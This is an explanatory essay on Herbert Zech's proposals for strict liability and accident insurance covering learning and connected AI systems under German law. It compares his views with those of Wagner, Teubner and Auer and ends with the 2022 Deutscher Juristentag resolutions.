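# Herbert Zech on liability for autonomous AI systems in German law

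## Herbert Zech's work and the German law he starts from

Herbert Zech is a German legal scholar who studies how private law should deal with new technologies. He is a professor at Humboldt University Berlin and a director at the Weizenbaum Institute, which researches the networked society. Much of his work concerns liability, the rules on who pays when one person's activity harms another. Machines that learn are a challenge for these rules. If a robot injures a visitor even though its maker built it and its owner used it properly, the visitor will usually bear the loss under German law. Zech proposed changes in a 2020 expert report for the Deutscher Juristentag, a congress of German lawyers that votes on recommendations to the legislature, and the congress debated them in 2022.

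### Gains, risks and information

Zech trained in law and biology. Before moving to Berlin, he taught private law at the University of Basel with a focus on the life sciences, and he drew many of his early examples from genetic engineering. His argument about liability goes back to the lecture he gave at the University of Bayreuth for his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. The resulting article, *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* ("strict liability and new technologies"; Zech 2013), starts from patent law. A patent gives the inventor the gains from a new technology for a limited time, but no general rule assigns the risks in the same way. Zech thought that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should also carry the losses it causes.

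One objection is that competitors may copy an innovation and drive its price down, leaving the innovator with the liability but no profit. Firms that foresee this might not innovate at all. Zech replies that intellectual property exists for this situation, because patents and, for software, copyright keep imitators out. He concedes that they do not keep out a rival who meets the same need by other means. His reply therefore answers only part of the objection, since a firm with a valid patent can lose its market to a substitute and still owe damages.

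His other main subject is information. In a 2012 book, *Information als Schutzgegenstand* ("information as an object of protection"), he examined what a legal right in information could attach to. Zech (2020), in *Risiken digitaler Systeme* ("risks of digital systems"), returns to that work and distinguishes the meaning of a piece of information from the signs that express it and the physical structure that holds it. For a written recipe, these are its meaning, its wording and the sheet of paper. Because anyone can copy the wording onto another sheet, lawyers can treat it as an object in its own right. Data are information expressed in machine-readable signs.

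This bears directly on accidents. When something goes wrong with a conventional program, an expert can read its wording. A trained neural network has no wording to read, because its rules exist only in the state of the whole network, as numerical weights on the connections, and no single weight stands for an instruction that a person could read.

### Three routes to damages

German law starts from fault. Under § 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB), a person who culpably injures someone else's body, health or property must pay for the damage. If a supermarket ignores a safety update that the producer offers for its cleaning robot, and the robot knocks over a customer, the supermarket has breached a duty of care and owes damages. If it had installed the update, trained its staff and maintained the machine, it would probably owe nothing. Zech discusses how these rules apply to robots in a chapter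 for the volume that Gless and Seelmann (2016) published as *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* ("intelligent agents and the law"). Courts decide how much care a person owes by looking for precautions that were possible and reasonable and weighing costs against benefits, and they expect more where life and limb are at stake. The provision mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) applies even when no one was careless. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), the keeper of a car, roughly the person who runs it on their own account, must pay for injuries that the car causes in operation. If a tyre bursts on a well-maintained car and the car hits a pedestrian, the keeper is liable, and the law requires insurance for such claims. The legislature allows driving because it is useful, but since it is also dangerous, those who keep cars must bear the cost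 of the accidents.

Fault liability and strict liability differ not only in what the victim has to prove but also in whether the conduct is lawful. Fault liability presupposes unlawful conduct, and anyone it threatens can ask a court to stop it. Strict liability attaches to lawful conduct. Zech argues that judges who want to help victims of a new technology could come close to strict liability without a statute by demanding a level of care that nobody can meet. But this would also make the technology unlawful, and anyone at risk from it could then have it stopped.

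Product liability gives the victim a claim against the producer. If a robotic lawnmower leaves the factory with a loose blade that flies off and cuts a neighbour, the producer pays under the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG). The neighbour does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless, but must show that the mower was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people could reasonably expect. Lawyers distinguish between design, manufacturing and instruction defects.

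Lawyers often class this as strict liability too, but Zech disagrees in his chapter for Gless and Seelmann. Like the tort scholar Gerhard Wagner, he argues that selling a defective product is itself a breach of duty, so the test for a defect largely takes the place of the test for fault. A producer whose product harms someone is not liable under the Act if the product was not defective. Producers also owe duties of care under § 823(1), which continue after the sale. They must monitor how their products behave, warn or recall where necessary and, for robots, supply the software updates needed for safety.

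German strict liability exists only where a statute creates it. The legislature has passed such statutes piece by piece for railways, cars, aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines, mining and genetic engineering, among others. Courts refuse to extend them to new dangers by analogy, though some scholars would allow it. In 2016 Zech found no such statute for robots. Self-driving cars fall under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act like any other car, but no comparable rule covers a care robot that breaks a patient's arm, so the patient has to base a claim on a breach of duty or a defect.

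This piecemeal approach works worst for new technologies because they carry what lawyers call development risk, the risk of a danger that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover when the product or activity was launched. The standard German example is Contergan, the brand name of thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects. The legislature responded with strict liability for medicines that covers undiscoverable dangers. Later statutes on genetic engineering and environmental damage also cover them, but general product liability does not. The 1985 European directive behind the German Act exempted producers from liability for development risks unless a member state chose otherwise, and by Zech's count in 2013 only Finland and Luxembourg had chosen full liability.

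The exception looks less arbitrary on Zech's account, in which product liability corrects the imbalance that arises because the producer knows more about the product than the buyer does. Where nobody could have known of the danger, there is no imbalance to correct. Strict liability for a technology addresses a different problem, which is that everybody knows too little. The Genetic Engineering Act fits this reading rather well, since producers of genetically modified products cannot plead development risk even though product liability otherwise applies to them.

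A producer can escape liability for development risks. In his chapter for Gless and Seelmann, Zech argues that a learning robot's surprising behaviour is not such a risk, because the producer knows from the start that the machine will pick up behaviour nobody specified, and only the particular accident is a surprise. The IT lawyer Astrid Auer-Reinsdorff calls these cases "Anlernfehler", or training errors. If Zech is right, the defence for development risks protects makers of learning machines much less than it first appears.

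### What robotics, learning and connectivity change

The 2020 paper is a longer version of the technical chapter of the Juristentag report. In it, Zech identifies three developments that make digital systems harder for liability law to deal with.

A purely virtual system can damage a reputation directly, but it can injure a person or damage property only if its output leads someone else to act. A robot can cause physical harm without that human step, because it takes in information through sensors, processes it and acts through motors or other actuators. Computers rarely caused such harm directly in the past, though a programming error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, injured patients in the 1980s. It becomes common once robots move among people at home and on the street. Zech does not claim that the total amount of harm must rise. That depends on how dangerous the old way of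 doing the job was, and a robot with good sensors may avoid collisions that a cruder machine would cause.

A system's ability to learn makes its behaviour harder to foresee. Developers train these systems because they cannot write a rule for every situation. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 100,000 possible games and chess has around 10^120, but nobody can even estimate the number of situations a robot could meet in everyday surroundings. Developers therefore let the system derive its rules from data, without fully knowing what they are. An inspector who cannot read the rules has to test the system's safety by running it and watching what it does.

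Zech uses the word "unpredictable" fairly carefully. An autonomous system is hard to predict because its behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its programmer may not know. A neural network still generally gives the same output for exactly the same input, and chance as such is no great difficulty, since lawyers and engineers already work with probabilities. Networks with feedback loops might also show spontaneous behaviour that nobody could foresee even in principle, but in 2020 Zech regarded that as a matter for the future, at least for robots in daily life.

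Explaining the accident afterwards is a separate problem, and a serious one if even an expert cannot understand the system. An ordinary user's lack of understanding matters little, because a court can appoint an expert, as it does for a car engine. Methods of "explainable AI" can help, for example by marking the parts of the training images that shaped what a network learned, but they identify only probable causes. A full explanation would also need a record of the training data, and even storing that data could be a problem for a machine that learns from its own sensors.

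Connectivity, the third development, may be the hardest for the law. A connected machine acts on data from other machines, companies and public bodies. Faulty data or a deliberate attack can cause an accident, and in either case a very large number of people may have contributed. The American scholar Jack Balkin speaks of the "work of many hands". Liability law is designed to trace a harm to the conduct of particular people, and this can fail when there are enough connections. Even if nobody can establish why a robot swerved, the robot itself can still be identified, so a legal rule can attach to it. A fault claim requires more, because the victim has to identify somebody's breach.

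### Who controls a learning system

Liability for a risk makes most sense when it falls on someone who can influence that risk. With a conventional program, that is largely the programmer, who determines the rules completely. In Zech's account, the programmer of a learning system keeps some control, deciding whether the system can learn at all, which parts of it can change, and which limits it may not cross. But it is difficult to build limits that the programmer can prove will hold.

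The rest of the control passes to whoever trains the system, and how much the trainer gets depends on the method. In supervised learning, the trainer already knows the right answers and uses them to label examples, such as pictures of cats and dogs. In reinforcement learning, the system tries for itself and the trainer tells it whether it got the answer right. In unsupervised learning, the trainer has the least control, because the system looks for patterns the trainer does not know. The choice of data matters under every method, because a system can learn the wrong thing from bad data. For example, a system meant to recognise images may learn from the captions instead. If the design allows it, someone can also stop the learning at a chosen point and "freeze" the result, which restores a good deal of control.

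The trainer may work for the producer or be the customer. A hospital that goes on training a diagnostic system with its own patients' data influences what the system does, while a family that switches on a finished household robot does not. Zech therefore asks who trained each system, for how long, and whether it was still learning after it reached the market, since the labels "producer" and "user" are too coarse to capture these differences.

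For consumer robots, though, he sees control moving clearly towards the producer, because a fully automated machine needs nothing from its user beyond the decision to deploy it. In the chapter for Gless and Seelmann, Zech concludes that an autonomous robot is a technical product risk and that § 833 BGB, which makes keepers of pets strictly liable, does not fit it well. Many lawyers find the comparison with animals tempting, and animals are unpredictable too. But a dog's owner can train and restrain it, whereas a consumer has hardly any influence on how a robot's learned behaviour turns out. The producer can at least try to steer and limit that behaviour through programming.

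### Automation risk and autonomy risk

In the same 2016 chapter, Zech draws a distinction that he uses in much of his later work. He defines automation as a process running without human help, and he attributes the risk specific to highly and fully automated robots to the automatic control of parts that can exert force. He then breaks this automation risk down. Complex software can fail, although engineers have known that since the 1970s and 1980s and seem to be getting better at preventing it. Mobile robots can meet strangers, whereas a robot behind a factory fence endangers mainly the workforce. Connected robots can act on someone else's bad data, a danger that he has treated separately from automation risk since 2020.

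Autonomy here means that a system changes the rules behind its own behaviour, not just that it operates without a driver. Autonomy risk arises because nobody can fully foresee what self-learning algorithms will do. A satellite navigation system is autonomous only in a weak sense, because it changes the route when it receives a traffic report but keeps the same method of calculating routes. Zech thought that a legally relevant autonomy risk probably begins where the machine changes the method itself. This risk is hard to measure, but anyone can establish whether a machine can do this.

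The 2016 test gives an awkward result for a neural network that a producer trains, freezes and sells. The network no longer changes its own rules, so by that test it looks merely automated. Yet no programmer wrote those rules, and the producer may be unable to predict how the network will react to a situation missing from the training data. The approach in the 2020 paper fits this case better, because there Zech starts from the ability to learn and treats freezing as one way to regain control. For the same reason, it seems safer to read autonomy as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property.

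In his 2016 chapter for Gless and Seelmann, Zech assessed machines differently depending on whether they were automated or autonomous. He argued that selling or using automated machines is in principle compatible with the duty of care, especially if they cause fewer accidents than the machines they replace. He presumed the opposite for autonomous robots. As long as nobody can properly estimate their risk, he saw good reasons to treat them as defective by design, and to treat their use outside enclosed spaces as a breach of duty. He allowed exceptions for robots in confined areas, for expert users who can intervene, and for properly secured trials. He also suggested that during a transitional period, producers should let a robot's behaviour change only through updates that a human has checked.

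That presumption is strict, and it protects victims indirectly, because they can claim damages on the ground that the robot should not have been there. It lasts only as long as the robots remain unlawful. Zech expected that the legislature would have to decide whether to admit autonomous robots to public spaces. A statute admitting them would have to provide that learned behaviour is not a defect if the producer has kept to the state of the art. A careful producer and a careful user would then both have done their duty, and a person injured by the robot would have no claim against either unless the legislature also created strict liability.

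## Zech's case for strict liability and his proposals

Zech's reasons for wanting strict liability are mostly economic. He first gave them in the 2013 article, for new technologies in general, and then applied them to digital systems in his report for the Deutscher Juristentag. That report is the first in the printed volume *Verhandlungen des 73. Deutschen Juristentages, Band 1* (2020), and the German National Library offers only the volume's table of contents online. Two shorter texts by Zech make the same case. *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("liability for artificial intelligence"), a 2020 lecture in Bitburg, gives the reasoning and a plan in stages. *Liability for AI* (*ERA Forum* 22, 2021) restates the argument for European readers and gives the report's page numbers for the main proposals.

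### Care and activity

Anyone who runs a dangerous machine decides how carefully to run it and how often, if at all. Fault liability influences only the level of care. An operator who has taken the care the law requires pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how often to run the machine.

Suppose a delivery robot's run through a town is worth 25 to its operator. Without precautions, the expected harm to passers-by (the probability of an accident times the damage) is 50. Precautions costing 10 reduce it to 20, and the courts require them. Under fault liability, the operator takes the precautions to avoid liability for the harm, sends the robot out and keeps 15. But the passers-by bear an expected harm of 20, so the run leaves everyone taken together 5 worse off. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay the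 20 as well and would lose 5, so it cancels the run. A run worth 60 would leave the operator with 50 under fault liability and 30 under strict liability, so it goes ahead under both.

With these figures, the two rules lead to different decisions only for runs worth between 10 and 30. The value of those runs covers the cost of precautions but not the remaining harm as well, and under fault liability the passers-by bear that harm. In the lecture, Zech describes this as promoting technology at the expense of the people it affects, which may be what happened in the early phase of industrialisation. He finds it unacceptable today, partly because it is unjust and partly because people may turn against a technology if they have to bear the cost of its accidents.

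One argument for leaving some losses with victims is that people who may have to bear a loss will try to avoid it. Zech accepts this where people understand the danger and can keep away from it. But most people know little about a new kind of robot, and they cannot keep away from machines that are everywhere. He mentions that a statute could give them a choice, for example by requiring that users be able to switch off a system's ability to learn. That would help the owner of a household robot more than a bystander.

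### What a court would have to know

The robot example assumes that the court requires the right precautions. To identify them, a judge has to know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. This is feasible for a familiar technology, and the state can then set the standard itself, but when a technology is still under development, its developers know far more than any judge, authority or legislature. The judge also decides after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand, and may therefore be too strict. Since there is no settled case law on a new technology, firms cannot tell in advance what the courts will expect.

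Strict liability makes the court's estimate unnecessary. The state makes the injurer pay for the harm and leaves the injurer to work out how much care and activity are worthwhile. Zech calls this delegating the assessment of the risk in the 2013 article.

Suppose the operator knows of a better sensor that the court has never heard of. It costs another 5 and reduces the expected harm from 20 to 8. Under fault liability, buying the sensor would be a waste of money. Under strict liability, it saves the operator 12 for a cost of 5, and the run that was worth 25 now yields a surplus of 2. The operator sends the robot out again, and this time society gains from it. Zech argues more generally that a firm that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to keep improving the technology until it is safe enough to use.

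Zech acknowledges that strict liability works as an incentive only if the liable firm can improve the technology. A company that buys its robots cannot redesign them, but it can refuse to pay much for dangerous ones, and Zech relies on purchase contracts to pass the incentive back to the manufacturer. The firm must also have the money to pay claims, because a company with hardly any capital could take the profits from a risky machine and go bankrupt when the claims arrive. Zech would prevent this through compulsory liability insurance, which he thinks is better suited to small risks that occur in large numbers, or by requiring financial cover in advance, as German law does for genetic engineering.

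### Risks that nobody knows about

Some legal economists reject liability for development risks altogether. Schäfer and Ott, whose German textbook Zech cites, argue that a firm cannot take account of a danger that nobody can recognise. If they are right, strict liability would compensate the victims of such dangers but would not change anyone's behaviour, and the case for applying it to new technology would be much weaker.

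Zech replies that novelty is itself a warning. A firm may not know what is dangerous about a new technology, but it can know that the technology is new and that hardly anyone has studied its risks. He takes this from the Austrian scholar Koziol, who thought liability for development risks defensible if people can at least recognise that they cannot identify the risks. Known and unknown risks also differ by degree, since people can estimate risks with more or less confidence. A firm with only a vague warning can wait for more research, and if it goes ahead, it will be as careful as it can.

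This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker kind of steering than the robot example suggests. An operator that knows only that the expected harm lies between 5 and 50 cannot work out whether a run is worthwhile, and Zech concedes that it cannot determine the best level of activity with any certainty. Liability still gives the operator a reason to be cautious and to find out more, for example by testing the robot in a closed yard or starting with three robots instead of three hundred.

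Schäfer and Ott would like society to reward people who discover dangers like those of asbestos, which was long thought harmless. But they doubt that liability would have led the operator of a public building full of asbestos to do the research. Zech answers that this doubt doesn't apply where people can recognise a danger at least in the abstract. His answer fits a learning robot better than a material that has been in use for decades, because people no longer have the material's novelty as a reason to suspect danger.

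### Does strict liability deter innovation?

Zech regards this as the most important argument against his proposal. He answers it by comparing strict liability with regulation. Strict liability doesn't forbid anything and lets firms decide whether a technology is worth its risks. A regulator who knows too little about those risks and wants to be safe may have to ban the technology. The regulator could instead require a permit, but would then need to know enough to decide which firms should get one. Zech borrows the legal scholar Spiecker genannt Döhmann's description of this kind of liability as a "freedom-emphasising uncertainty rule".

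The strength of this argument depends on what the legislature would otherwise do. If the alternative is a ban, strict liability is clearly the milder measure. If the alternative is to leave fault liability as it is, strict liability does stop some activities, including the robot run worth 25. Zech can defend stopping that run on the ground that it does more harm than good, but only if the operator receives the whole benefit. If the run also reduced traffic in the town, a benefit worth 10, society would gain 5 from it overall, yet strict liability would still deter the operator from running the robot. Patents return part of such wider benefits to inventors, but they do little for a company that runs robots it has bought.

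Zech also wants to make the liability calculable. In his 2021 article, he calls for clear conditions, clear legal consequences and a maximum amount. The maximum is partly for the insurers. In 2013 he had already named insurability as a possible weak point, because insurers find it hard to cover a risk that nobody can estimate. But a cap can also make a harmful activity profitable. If it reduced the robot operator's expected liability from 20 to 14, the run would earn a profit of 1 and go ahead, although society would still lose 5. The cap should therefore be high enough to matter only in rare disasters, or it will bring back part of the problem that strict liability is meant to solve.

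### From everything new to a list of systems

In 2013 Zech wanted a single liability rule for all new technologies, so that the first victims of each one would not have to wait for a separate statute. He rejected a rule covering every "special danger" and one covering every use of technology as too vague. A rule for machines that use a lot of energy would have been clearer but outdated, since genetic engineering is risky without using much energy. He therefore settled on novelty as the criterion.

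Zech's draft rule has three sentences. The first says that if a novel technology injures someone's life, body or property, its economic user must pay. The second ends this liability 20 years after the technology first became known to the public. The third defines "technology" as any instruction for producing a result through a foreseeable chain of causes. Zech took the 20 years from the maximum term of a patent, and noted that inventors would have a reason to publish, because the period would not start until they did. One of his examples was the electronic cigarette. Its patent application was published in early 2006, so liability under his rule would have lasted until about early 2026.

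For digital systems he proposes something narrower, and the lecture sets it out as a plan in three stages:

- In the short term, courts adjust duties of care and the rules on who has to prove what. Product liability plays a large part here.
- In the medium term, the legislature considers strict liability for certain digital systems, which the statute would have to define clearly.
- In the long term, when people can no longer escape digital systems, Germany discusses whether to introduce an accident insurance for harm caused by AI.

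The first stage fits awkwardly with what Zech says about courts. He objects that very high duties of care move decisions from the legislature to judges, and he calls the resulting legal uncertainty "verheerend" (devastating) for incentives. A duty of care also cannot cover a danger that nobody could have known about. The first stage makes most sense as a stopgap, since courts can act at once and a statute takes years.

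The second stage needs a list of systems, or at least a definition that works like one. In the 2021 article, Zech suggests considering both the technology and the sector where people use it, so a learning robot might be on the list when used in a care home but not in a fenced warehouse. The advantage over the 2013 rule is that firms can tell in advance whether they are liable. The drawback is that a machine nobody thought of stays off the list until the legislature adds it, a delay he wanted to avoid in 2013.

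### Producers, professional operators and consumers

Because Zech treats even learning systems as tools, he looks for the liable party among people and companies. In 2013 his main test was who profits. He argued that a company should be liable if it uses an invention commercially or licenses it to others, but that a developer who merely invents something should not, because that would amount to liability for doing science. He pointed to the Genetic Engineering Act, which makes the company that markets genetically modified seed liable rather than the farmer who sows it.

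In Zech's 2021 article, the main test is risk control, which depends on causing the risk, knowing about it and being able to change it. Profit has become secondary. The European Parliament's draft of October 2020 counted someone as a frontend operator only if they both controlled the risk and benefited from the system. Zech asks whether it makes sense for a person in full control to escape liability because they do not benefit. He adds that this would rarely happen, since anyone who fully controls a risk will almost always benefit at least indirectly.

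Zech proposes that strict liability for high-risk systems fall primarily on producers (Juristentag report, pp. A 100–101). Producers are largely in control of the risk, since automation turns drivers into passengers. They also tend to know most about the risk, and strict liability is supposed to put that knowledge to use. Zech thinks existing product liability would not be enough because it works much like fault liability.

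The second group Zech would hold strictly liable is professional operators. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars decides how many to send out, on which roads and in what weather, and it learns from every trip. Zech would limit this liability to operators with special expertise, meaning those whose main business is operating digital systems. That limit is narrower than his reasoning supports. A hospital that keeps training its diagnostic system also has some control, but it would apparently not be strictly liable because its main business is treating patients. Elsewhere in the article, he refers more broadly to commercial actors, which would include the hospital.

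Consumers would not be strictly liable under Zech's proposals. They have little control over the systems and no special knowledge that strict liability could put to use, and Zech expects that even deciding not to use a system will become harder as more of life goes digital. German law does make private car owners strictly liable, even though they can do little about a bursting tyre, but Zech explains that this liability serves mainly to spread losses through compulsory insurance. He accepts that as a good reason in its own right but doubts that it would carry over easily to digital systems, because there will be so many of them to insure.

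### A collision caused by false data

Zech himself pointed out that the 2013 rule offers no solution where it is unclear what caused the harm. Connected systems make such cases more likely. For example, a company might run a fleet of self-driving taxis. If a traffic-data service wrongly reports that a junction is clear, one of the taxis could hit a cyclist even though it was well built and well maintained.

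The cyclist can claim damages from the fleet company, which is strictly liable as the keeper of the car. But the taxi may have combined reports from dozens of vehicles and platforms, and it may be impossible to show afterwards which reports contributed to the accident. If so, the fleet company cannot recover its money from the data service, and the service has no financial reason to check its data. Zech warns that strict liability for the party who is easy to find can lead more distant parties to take less care. Insurance for the fleet may also become too expensive, while the companies behind the false data pay nothing towards it. A legal presumption about causation would not solve this, because it can only apply to an identifiable party.

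For such cases, Zech proposes insurance that would replace liability (Juristentag report, pp. A 105–110). He models it on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. The cyclist would have to show only that the use of a system covered by the insurance was an essential condition of the injury, not who caused the collision. The fund would pay the cyclist directly, and the fleet company would no longer be liable. The source of the false report would no longer affect the cyclist's claim.

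In the lecture, Zech suggests insuring everyone but collecting contributions only from those whose knowledge gives them influence over the risk, typically producers and professional operators. The fleet company and the car's manufacturer would contribute, but the cyclist would not. A public body would run the scheme, much as the Berufsgenossenschaften do now for workplace accident insurance. It could issue binding rules. It would also learn about the risks from the accidents it handles and could share this information with the public, which would reduce the lack of knowledge that makes it hard for courts to set the right level of care.

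The fund could create moral hazard. If it pays for every accident and all members contribute the same amount, a fleet company can save money by being careless. In 2013 Zech criticized insurance on the victim's side for removing the injurer's incentive to take care. He now thinks the scheme can restore that incentive in two ways.

After paying the cyclist, the fund could seek recourse against the data service by proving that the service had breached a duty. This brings back the problem of proof, but Zech thinks an insurer is on a more equal footing with technology companies than an accident victim is. An insurer might also notice that the same service had supplied data in a dozen other collisions, which no single cyclist could discover.

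The other is to grade the contributions. Operators of more dangerous kinds of systems would pay more, and certain kinds of misconduct would incur a surcharge. The basic rate depends only on the class of system, so the fund can set it without knowing what caused any particular collision, but careful and careless firms within a class pay the same basic rate. To charge careless firms more, the fund has to establish misconduct, which it could do through an inspection before anyone is hurt.

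Neither recourse nor a surcharge is sure to make the data service pay. Recourse fails if even the fund cannot trace the false report, and a surcharge affects only firms that contribute. A company that merely sells data is neither a producer nor an operator, so it would not contribute under the lecture's list. It might have to under the 2021 article, where Zech would choose contributors by their risk control in the abstract, because a company whose data steer cars through a junction has some control over the risk. He does not say whether data suppliers should contribute, and he writes that their liability still needs a thorough examination.

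## Rival German positions and the 2022 Juristentag vote

Zech wants strict liability for certain machines partly because they learn and act on data from a network. Gerhard Wagner, who also teaches at Humboldt University, does not think either property makes a machine especially dangerous.

### Wagner's case for caution

In a 2020 article on responsibility for digital technology, Wagner argues that general tort law is technology-neutral and that reform calls for caution. The same rule, § 823(1) BGB, protects a pedestrian from both a careless cyclist and a badly maintained robot, and courts can work out what care requires in each case.

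A special statute could also treat two machines differently although they do the same job. Suppose a hospital can move its laundry with carts that staff steer or with carts that steer themselves. The staff-steered carts cause four accidents a year, one of them through carelessness. The self-steering carts cause two, neither through carelessness. Every accident costs €1,000. If strict liability applies only to the self-steering carts, the hospital pays €2,000 a year for their accidents but only €1,000 for those of the staff-steered carts, because it is liable only for the careless one. It then has a reason to keep the staff-steered carts, although they cause twice as many accidents.

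Zech could answer that courts know roughly what care to expect from someone pushing a cart, but know much less about a learning machine. That is a reason to start with the new machines, but the distortion would remain unless the same liability applied to both kinds of cart. Zech's proposals for digital systems do not go that far.

Wagner and Zech agree that product liability is in substance fault liability and that automation moves control from users to producers. Wagner also accepts the economic argument about how often people run dangerous machines.

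Zech and Wagner disagree about what makes a danger special. In a 2021 article on the European Parliament's draft regulation on AI liability, Wagner wrote that only the likelihood and severity of harm should decide whether a system is high-risk, and that whether it makes its own decisions is irrelevant. By this test, a heavy crane with conventional controls is a better candidate for strict liability than a toy robot that learns.

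Zech probably would not put the toy on his list either. A new care robot is a harder case because nobody yet knows how often it will injure someone. Wagner's test requires an estimate of that risk, and the lack of a good estimate is one of Zech's main reasons for leaving the assessment to firms instead of the state.

The other disagreement is about how the law should hold producers liable. The Parliament's draft would have made "backend operators" strictly liable too, meaning those who continuously shape a system's features and supply it with data and support. A robot maker that sends out regular updates could qualify. Wagner expected friction with product liability, which makes the same company pay only for defects. Zech wants producers to pay even without a defect, so he doesn't see the overlap as a reason to exclude them.

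Wagner also opposed a general clause that would let judges decide which systems are high-risk, because German law leaves that choice to the legislature. Zech later preferred a list of systems, which meets this objection. The Parliament had planned such a list as an annex to its draft but left it empty, and Wagner concluded that the Parliament could not agree on any field of application.

### Teubner's software agents

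Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, is much less content with existing law. He sees a gap in responsibility that grows as software makes more decisions. Suppose a pharmacy promises a clinic a delivery by noon. If an employee carelessly sends the parcel to the wrong town, § 278 BGB makes the pharmacy liable for the employee's fault as if it were the pharmacy's own. If routing software makes the same mistake, the pharmacy can escape liability by showing that it chose, maintained and supervised the software properly, leaving the clinic to bear the loss.

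Teubner would close the gap by giving software agents limited legal capacity. The routing program would count as the pharmacy's assistant, so the pharmacy would be liable for the program's mistakes. A purchasing program could conclude contracts in its owner's name, much as a human representative does.

The legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("software agents with legal capacity"), quotes Teubner's theses at length and rejects most of them. Teubner would grant software legal capacity if people program it to choose between alternatives under uncertainty, in a way that nobody can predict or correct afterwards. He does not require feelings or consciousness. He compares software with companies, which the law treats as persons although they have no mind either. He sees a company as a chain of communications rather than just a crowd of people.

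He also argues that it would be dishonest for lawyers to allow people to delegate decisions to algorithms and then pretend that no one has delegated anything. In his view, anyone who thinks such delegation violates human dignity should call for a ban.

Beckers and Teubner (2024), in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* ("digital actants, hybrids, swarms"), develop the idea into three liability regimes. For a single software agent, the person who uses it is liable for its wrong decisions. Where people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise behind them is liable. For swarms of connected systems, they propose a collective fund, similar to Zech's accident insurance for cases such as a taxi colliding with a cyclist because of false data.

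For single agents, Teubner's position differs fundamentally from Zech's. Teubner holds the user liable because the software decided wrongly, so a court needs a standard for judging the machine's decisions. If a delivery robot swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked bicycle, the judge has to decide whether a good robot would have swerved. Under Zech's strict liability, the operator pays for the bicycle whether or not the robot was right to swerve.

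Teubner's approach covers some losses that Zech's does not. In his Juristentag report, Zech proposes strict liability only for learning or connected systems that directly control hardware. A delivery robot's system does this, but a pharmacy's routing software only tells a driver where to go. If that software causes a clinic to receive its medicines late, the clinic would gain nothing from Zech's reform.

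### Auer's critique and Zech's view of machines as tools

Auer argues that Teubner's conclusion about legal status doesn't follow from his premises about communication. Lawyers don't have to treat software as an actor just because some sociological theories describe it as one. If communicating were enough, ecosystems and animal communities would qualify too, and she writes that she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. Collective responsibility doesn't require a new legal person either. Hundreds of people may contribute to a factory's product, yet product liability applies whatever legal form the producer has.

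She also rejects the threshold. Decisions under uncertainty are a technical risk that also occurs in construction planning and road traffic. In private law, autonomy is people's ability to shape their own affairs, for example by making contracts, and unpredictable behaviour is not a simpler version of that ability.

Auer's objection about incentives seems the most damaging. Suppose a company authorises an employee to buy goods for up to €10,000 and the employee orders €50,000 worth. The law can make the employee personally liable for exceeding that authority, which gives employees a reason to respect their limits. The threat of liability doesn't affect a purchasing program, and the company can simply program the limit in. Auer concludes that the rules on representatives have no purpose where the representative is software.

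This doesn't fully answer the pharmacy example, since Teubner makes the pharmacy pay, and a pharmacy does respond to costs. But the pharmacy can be liable without the software having legal capacity, because a statute could make companies liable for the failures of their programs as they are for those of their staff. Teubner's complaint about unequal treatment is therefore stronger than his case for giving software legal capacity.

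Auer doubts that the law has a liability gap. Damages are the exception in private law, and most accidental losses stay with the person who suffers them, so an uncompensated loss does not by itself show a gap. She expects courts to develop stricter duties for programming and using software, and rules on proof that depend on whose sphere a failure came from.

Zech also thinks that an uncompensated victim is not enough to justify strict liability. His separate reason is that strict liability affects how often people run dangerous machines, which Auer's point does not address. Auer agrees with Teubner that there was no need for a special strict liability in 2019, but she rejects his view that the risk of digital decisions differs in principle from the permitted dangers to which strict liability normally applies. She argues instead that too much is still uncertain for new liability statutes,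 whereas Zech sees that uncertainty as a reason to act.

Zech is closer to Auer on the status of machines. He regards digital systems as tools, however complex they become, and rejects electronic personhood, which the European Parliament raised in 2017 as an idea for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Beckers and Teubner also criticise electronic personhood, and the limited legal capacity they propose for software agents would not make a robot liable for its own debts.

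A robot that was a legal person would need money from somebody to pay damages. If its producer gave it €50,000 and it caused an injury costing €80,000, the victim would be €30,000 short unless someone else were also liable. The producer would have no reason to prevent damage beyond the €50,000. A larger endowment or compulsory insurance would protect the victim, but a legislature can require insurance from the producer or operator without making the robot a person.

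### The vote in Bonn

The Juristentag had planned to debate Zech's report in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the meeting until 21–23 September 2022, in Bonn. Its civil law section discussed whether the decisions of digital autonomous systems call for new rules on responsibility and liability. Besides Zech's report, the section had papers from Renata Jungo Brüngger, a member of Mercedes-Benz's board of management, Ina Ebert of the reinsurer Munich Re, and Thomas Riehm, a law professor in Passau.

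The section's resolutions came close to Zech's position on producers. The section recommended strict liability for producers of digital autonomous systems even where the product has no defect (no. 6). It said the legislature should create this liability through separate rules for particular sectors and grade it by each system's autonomy and risk (no. 7b). Grading liability by autonomy conflicts with Wagner's view that autonomy is irrelevant to how dangerous a system is.

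The section recommended two levels of liability for operators. The lower one would apply to operators of all digital systems, whatever their degree of autonomy (nos. 9 and 10). The law would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise. The models are § 831 BGB, under which an employer is liable for harm done by an assistant unless the employer chose and supervised the assistant carefully, and § 836 BGB, which has a similar rule for collapsing buildings. Because it used both models, the section did not have to decide whether a robot is more like an assistant or a building.

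In his report, Zech had considered whether courts could, without a new statute, draw on these provisions and the one on parental supervision to presume that a breach of duty caused the harm. The congress asked the legislature for a comparable presumption about operators' fault. That presumption is weaker than Zech's strict liability for professional operators, because a company that can prove it was careful pays nothing.

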